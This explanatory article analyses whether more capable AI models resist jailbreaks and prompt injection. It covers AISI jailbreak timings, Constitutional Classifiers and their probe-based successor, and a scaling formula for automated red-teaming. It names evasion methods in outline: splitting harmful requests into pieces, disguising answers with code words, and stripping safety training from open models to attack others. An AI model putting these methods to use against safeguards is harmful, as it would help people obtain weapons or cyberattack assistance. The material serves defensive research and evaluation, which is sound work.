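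The underlying problem is also similar, since in both systems the extra computation relies on the same network that made the original mistake. KataGo's search goes wrong when its network misjudges rings. A language model that takes a planted instruction for part of the user's task may spend the extra time working out how to follow it. In both cases, extra computation is best at fixing shallow mistakes. Search soon overcame the gift attack, which depends on a blind spot only two or three moves deep, but it struggled with rings. The o1 models likewise learned to ignore a marked block of text but not to settle what an ambiguous rule allows.

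Search in Go and reasoning in a language model differ in what unlimited computation could achieve. Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so a complete search would find the best move however bad the network was. A language model has no equivalent of such a search. More reasoning can't establish whether an email really came from the user's manager, or what a stranger plans to do with a chemistry answer. OpenAI's curves approach zero on tasks where the prompt contains everything needed to get the right answer, but they may not do so on other tasks.

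A Go opponent also has much less influence over the program's reasoning than an attacker has over a language model's. The opponent chooses moves, and KataGo then searches for as long as its operator has set. An attacker's text becomes part of what the language model reasons about, and it can cut the reasoning short or misdirect it. KataGo's search has no effect until the program plays a move, whereas a language model may leak a secret or use a tool while it is still reasoning.

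Language models have an advantage over KataGo because they can use advice. A person can explain the danger of rings to a novice in a sentence, but KataGo has to learn it from thousands of games. Wu and colleagues told QwQ-32B in its prompts not to follow instructions in the data, and they think longer reasoning helped mainly by giving the model time to recognise and apply that warning. With 16,000 tokens for reasoning, the model still followed about a quarter of the injected instructions.

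## What has made some deployed systems harder to fool?

Some AI services now take much more effort to jailbreak than the leading chatbots of 2023, when text found using small open models got GPT-4 to comply with almost half of a set of harmful requests. This is the best evidence for the expectation that AI systems would become harder to fool. But the companies also added new safeguards and paid people to attack their services, so greater capability may not be the cause.

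### Hours instead of minutes

AISI's experts measure effort by how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across many harmful requests. They tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

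Two systems can't establish a trend, and AISI doesn't name them, so they may come from different companies. AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the answers these jailbreaks produced were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Later results don't show the time needed to develop a jailbreak continuing to rise. The Decoder reports that AISI took 6 hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to help with cyberattacks. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported. Cyber requests may be harder to defend against than biological ones, so these times aren't directly comparable with the 7 hours.

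*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took less than $300 to jailbreak. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, though a better attacker might find one for less. All four are frontier models, so differences in capability are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

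### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of one of the safeguards behind these gains. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds two separate models to a chatbot. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through.

To train its classifiers, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category. Anthropic adds translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, it can edit the list and generate new examples.

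The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, because someone without expertise would need many correct answers to make a weapon. If a project needs ten detailed answers and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Retries would improve the odds, but a novice may not be able to tell which answers are wrong.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 3,200 to 7,400 hours trying. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Many of the highest-scoring reports relied on rewording the question until it looked harmless, or on getting answers so long that they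 happened to match the grading criteria.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which makes these results less impressive, because any system can be robust if it refuses enough. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chatbot.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the research, reports that 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours attacking it in a week. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

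The demo was easier to attack than a real service because participants got automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A company can normally investigate users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and fix a weakness once it finds one.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless, or get the chatbot to disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The classifier that checked the answer didn't receive the prompt, so it couldn't always decode the disguised terms.

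Disguises also made the chatbot less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that do even less damage to the answers.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and answer together. This took 50% more compute, so they looked for a way to use it less often. Their final system first applies a probe, which takes numbers that the chatbot's network has already computed while writing, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. This takes almost no extra compute. If the total looks suspicious, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

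final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage.

The table compares four designs. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The first row shows a later build of the 2025 design, which has a lower refusal rate than the version described above.

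| System | Compute, relative to the first row | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

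Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1% of what the chatbot itself uses.

The reduction in compute is much clearer than the gain in robustness. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is probably harder to break than the 2025 design, but a single flaw is too little evidence to be confident of that or to rank the system against the two designs in between.

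The bounty hunters may also have missed jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers would find. In the test of the third system in the table, they found no jailbreak that got detailed answers to every question. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

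### What caused the improvement

Sharma and colleagues tested one model with and without each layer of protection, using a sample of prompts from their bounty programme. With no safety training, the attacks succeeded about 16% of the time. Ordinary safety training cut this only to 14%. Adding the classifier that reads prompts cut it to 2%, and adding the one that reads answers cut it to 0.5%.

The 16% is low for a model without safety training, probably because attackers had reworded many requests so heavily that the answers no longer counted as harmful. In a separate test on thousands of machine-made jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Each test used the same chatbot with and without classifiers, so greater capability in the chatbot can't explain either drop.

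The same model can also be much harder to jailbreak on some topics than on others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Xander Davies of AISI describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. He says this is because companies invested specifically in a narrow set of requests. If general capability were the main protection, it should have helped with the other subjects too.

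Anthropic's Fable 5 gets some of its protection from a less capable model. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, but its classifiers detect requests about cyberattacks and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores much higher.

Money matters too. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty programme and later offered up to $25,000 for each universal jailbreak of an updated system. Along with its leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard for safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the standard consists entirely of defences that developers already use, which suggests that companies with weaker safeguards could catch up without new research or a more capable model.

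Developers have also improved the chatbots themselves. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the improvement to new techniques for training robustness. Astra differs from Sol in other ways too, so these figures can't show how much of the gain came from that training.

### How capability helps defenders

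Capability does contribute indirectly. Language models write the examples used to train Constitutional Classifiers, and the classifiers are language models with extra training. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at a given rate of false alarms. More training data also helped, and a good language model can produce it easily.

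The probe uses what the chatbot has already computed about the conversation. It only takes a weighted sum, but it caught almost as many jailbreaks as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5 in a fixed set of about 7,000 conversations. The two also made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

This supports the version of the expectation in which scale makes defensive training work better. A better model can help a company build a better defence, but the company still has to build it. AISI also warns that a more capable chatbot can be easier to attack if its defences don't keep up, because the attacker and chatbot may communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

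### How capability helps attackers

Attackers can use better models as well. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps by having language models try to jailbreak one another. The researchers first removed the attacking models' safety training so that these models wouldn't refuse. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, using four existing methods that imitate human red-teamers. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

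Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects. More capable models were both better attackers and harder targets. The typical relation across targets was

logit(S) = 1.73 × [logit(A) − logit(T)] − 0.79

S is the attack success rate, A is the attacker's exam score, and T is the target's. The logit of a number p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The part in square brackets is the capability gap. The formula can also be written without logarithms:

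odds of success = 0.45 × (attacker's odds ÷ target's odds)^1.73

Suppose two models each score 60% on the exam, which gives each odds of 1.5. Raising a score to 75% doubles the odds to 3. The formula then gives these success rates.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 75% | 12% |
| 75% | 75% | 31% |
| 75% | 60% | 60% |

If a developer improves its model and attackers don't improve, the attackers' success rate falls from 31% to 12%. If the attackers then improve by the same amount, the rate returns to 31%. In the last row, a company keeps an old model in service while attackers move to a newer one, and the old model becomes almost twice as easy to jailbreak.

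"Equally" here means that both sides multiply their odds by the same amount. Equal gains in percentage points can still favour one side. If a target goes from 80% to 90% while its attacker goes from 60% to 70%, the predicted attack success rate falls from about 8% to 4%.

The evidence for this formula is stronger for the attacker's capability than for the target's. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each target, so the 1.73 comes entirely from changing the attacker. The formula gives the target's capability equal weight in the opposite direction, but that assumption depends on comparing different companies' models, which also differ in safety training.

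The fitted curve explained 83% of the variation in how easy target models were to break (R² = 0.83), but the fit excluded four early Llama models that were much more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect safety training was the cause. Llama 2 was known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models lacked this extra robustness, even though many of them were more capable.

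In the public competitions, by contrast, capability explained only about 10% of the variation between models. Panfilov and colleagues covered a much wider range of capability, from a 1-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's o3. Their attackers also used fixed methods and had at most 25 attempts per request, while people in the competitions could keep trying and learn from what worked.

The same difference makes their forecast for human attackers doubtful. They assume that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and predict that human red-teaming will become less effective as models pass that level. The formula gives a success rate of about 2% against a target that scores 98%. But a score on an academic exam is a crude measure of how well someone can deceive a chatbot. Among the attacking models, success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science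 and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that people reuse tricks across requests, which their automated attackers did not do.

Google DeepMind's prompt-injection tests also suggest that attackers need good models, since Gemini 4 Argon sometimes broke itself where Gemini 3.8 Flash failed.

### Published defences against better attacks

Researchers have published many defences in addition to companies' own safeguards. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 of them with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the reported success rates in most of the original tests were near zero. Against two defences designed to stop prompt injection, existing attacks worked as little as 1% of the time and adapted attacks more than 95%. People in a competition with over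 500 participants also succeeded in every scenario.

This repeats what Tramèr and colleagues found with image classifiers in 2020. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing has become worse since then. Many researchers now test a defence only on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or run a standard automated attack without adapting it. A newer model can look robust on such a list just because its developer trained it on those jailbreaks.

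Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of compute because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so their result doesn't show that breaking these defences takes little compute. They also tested each defence separately, whereas a company can combine several and ban suspicious users. They didn't measure how quickly the compute needed for an attack rises with the compute used for defence. In the small classifiers that Howe and colleagues tested, that comparison favoured attackers.

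Constitutional Classifiers have passed a harder test than most of the 12 defenses passed in their original studies. Sharma and colleagues told the bounty hunters how the system worked and gave them weeks to adapt. But the bounty hunters were working for prizes and could stop once they had an answer with half the detail an unguarded model would give. A well-funded group that wanted the full answer might have kept going.

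### Who gets the better model first

Developers can now automate attacks on their own systems. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker and tested GPT-6 Astra with its latest internal attackers before release. It also checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked.

A leading developer can attack a new model with that same model before outsiders have access to it. In the formula from Panfilov and colleagues, the developer then has a capability gap of zero, while outsiders with weaker models have a negative gap. The developer can therefore find and fix some jailbreaks that outsiders would struggle to discover.

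That lead doesn't last long. AISI cites estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and anyone can remove the safety training from an open model and use the model to attack other systems. A company that stops improving its safeguards after release may have only a few months before attackers can download a model as capable as the one they are attacking.
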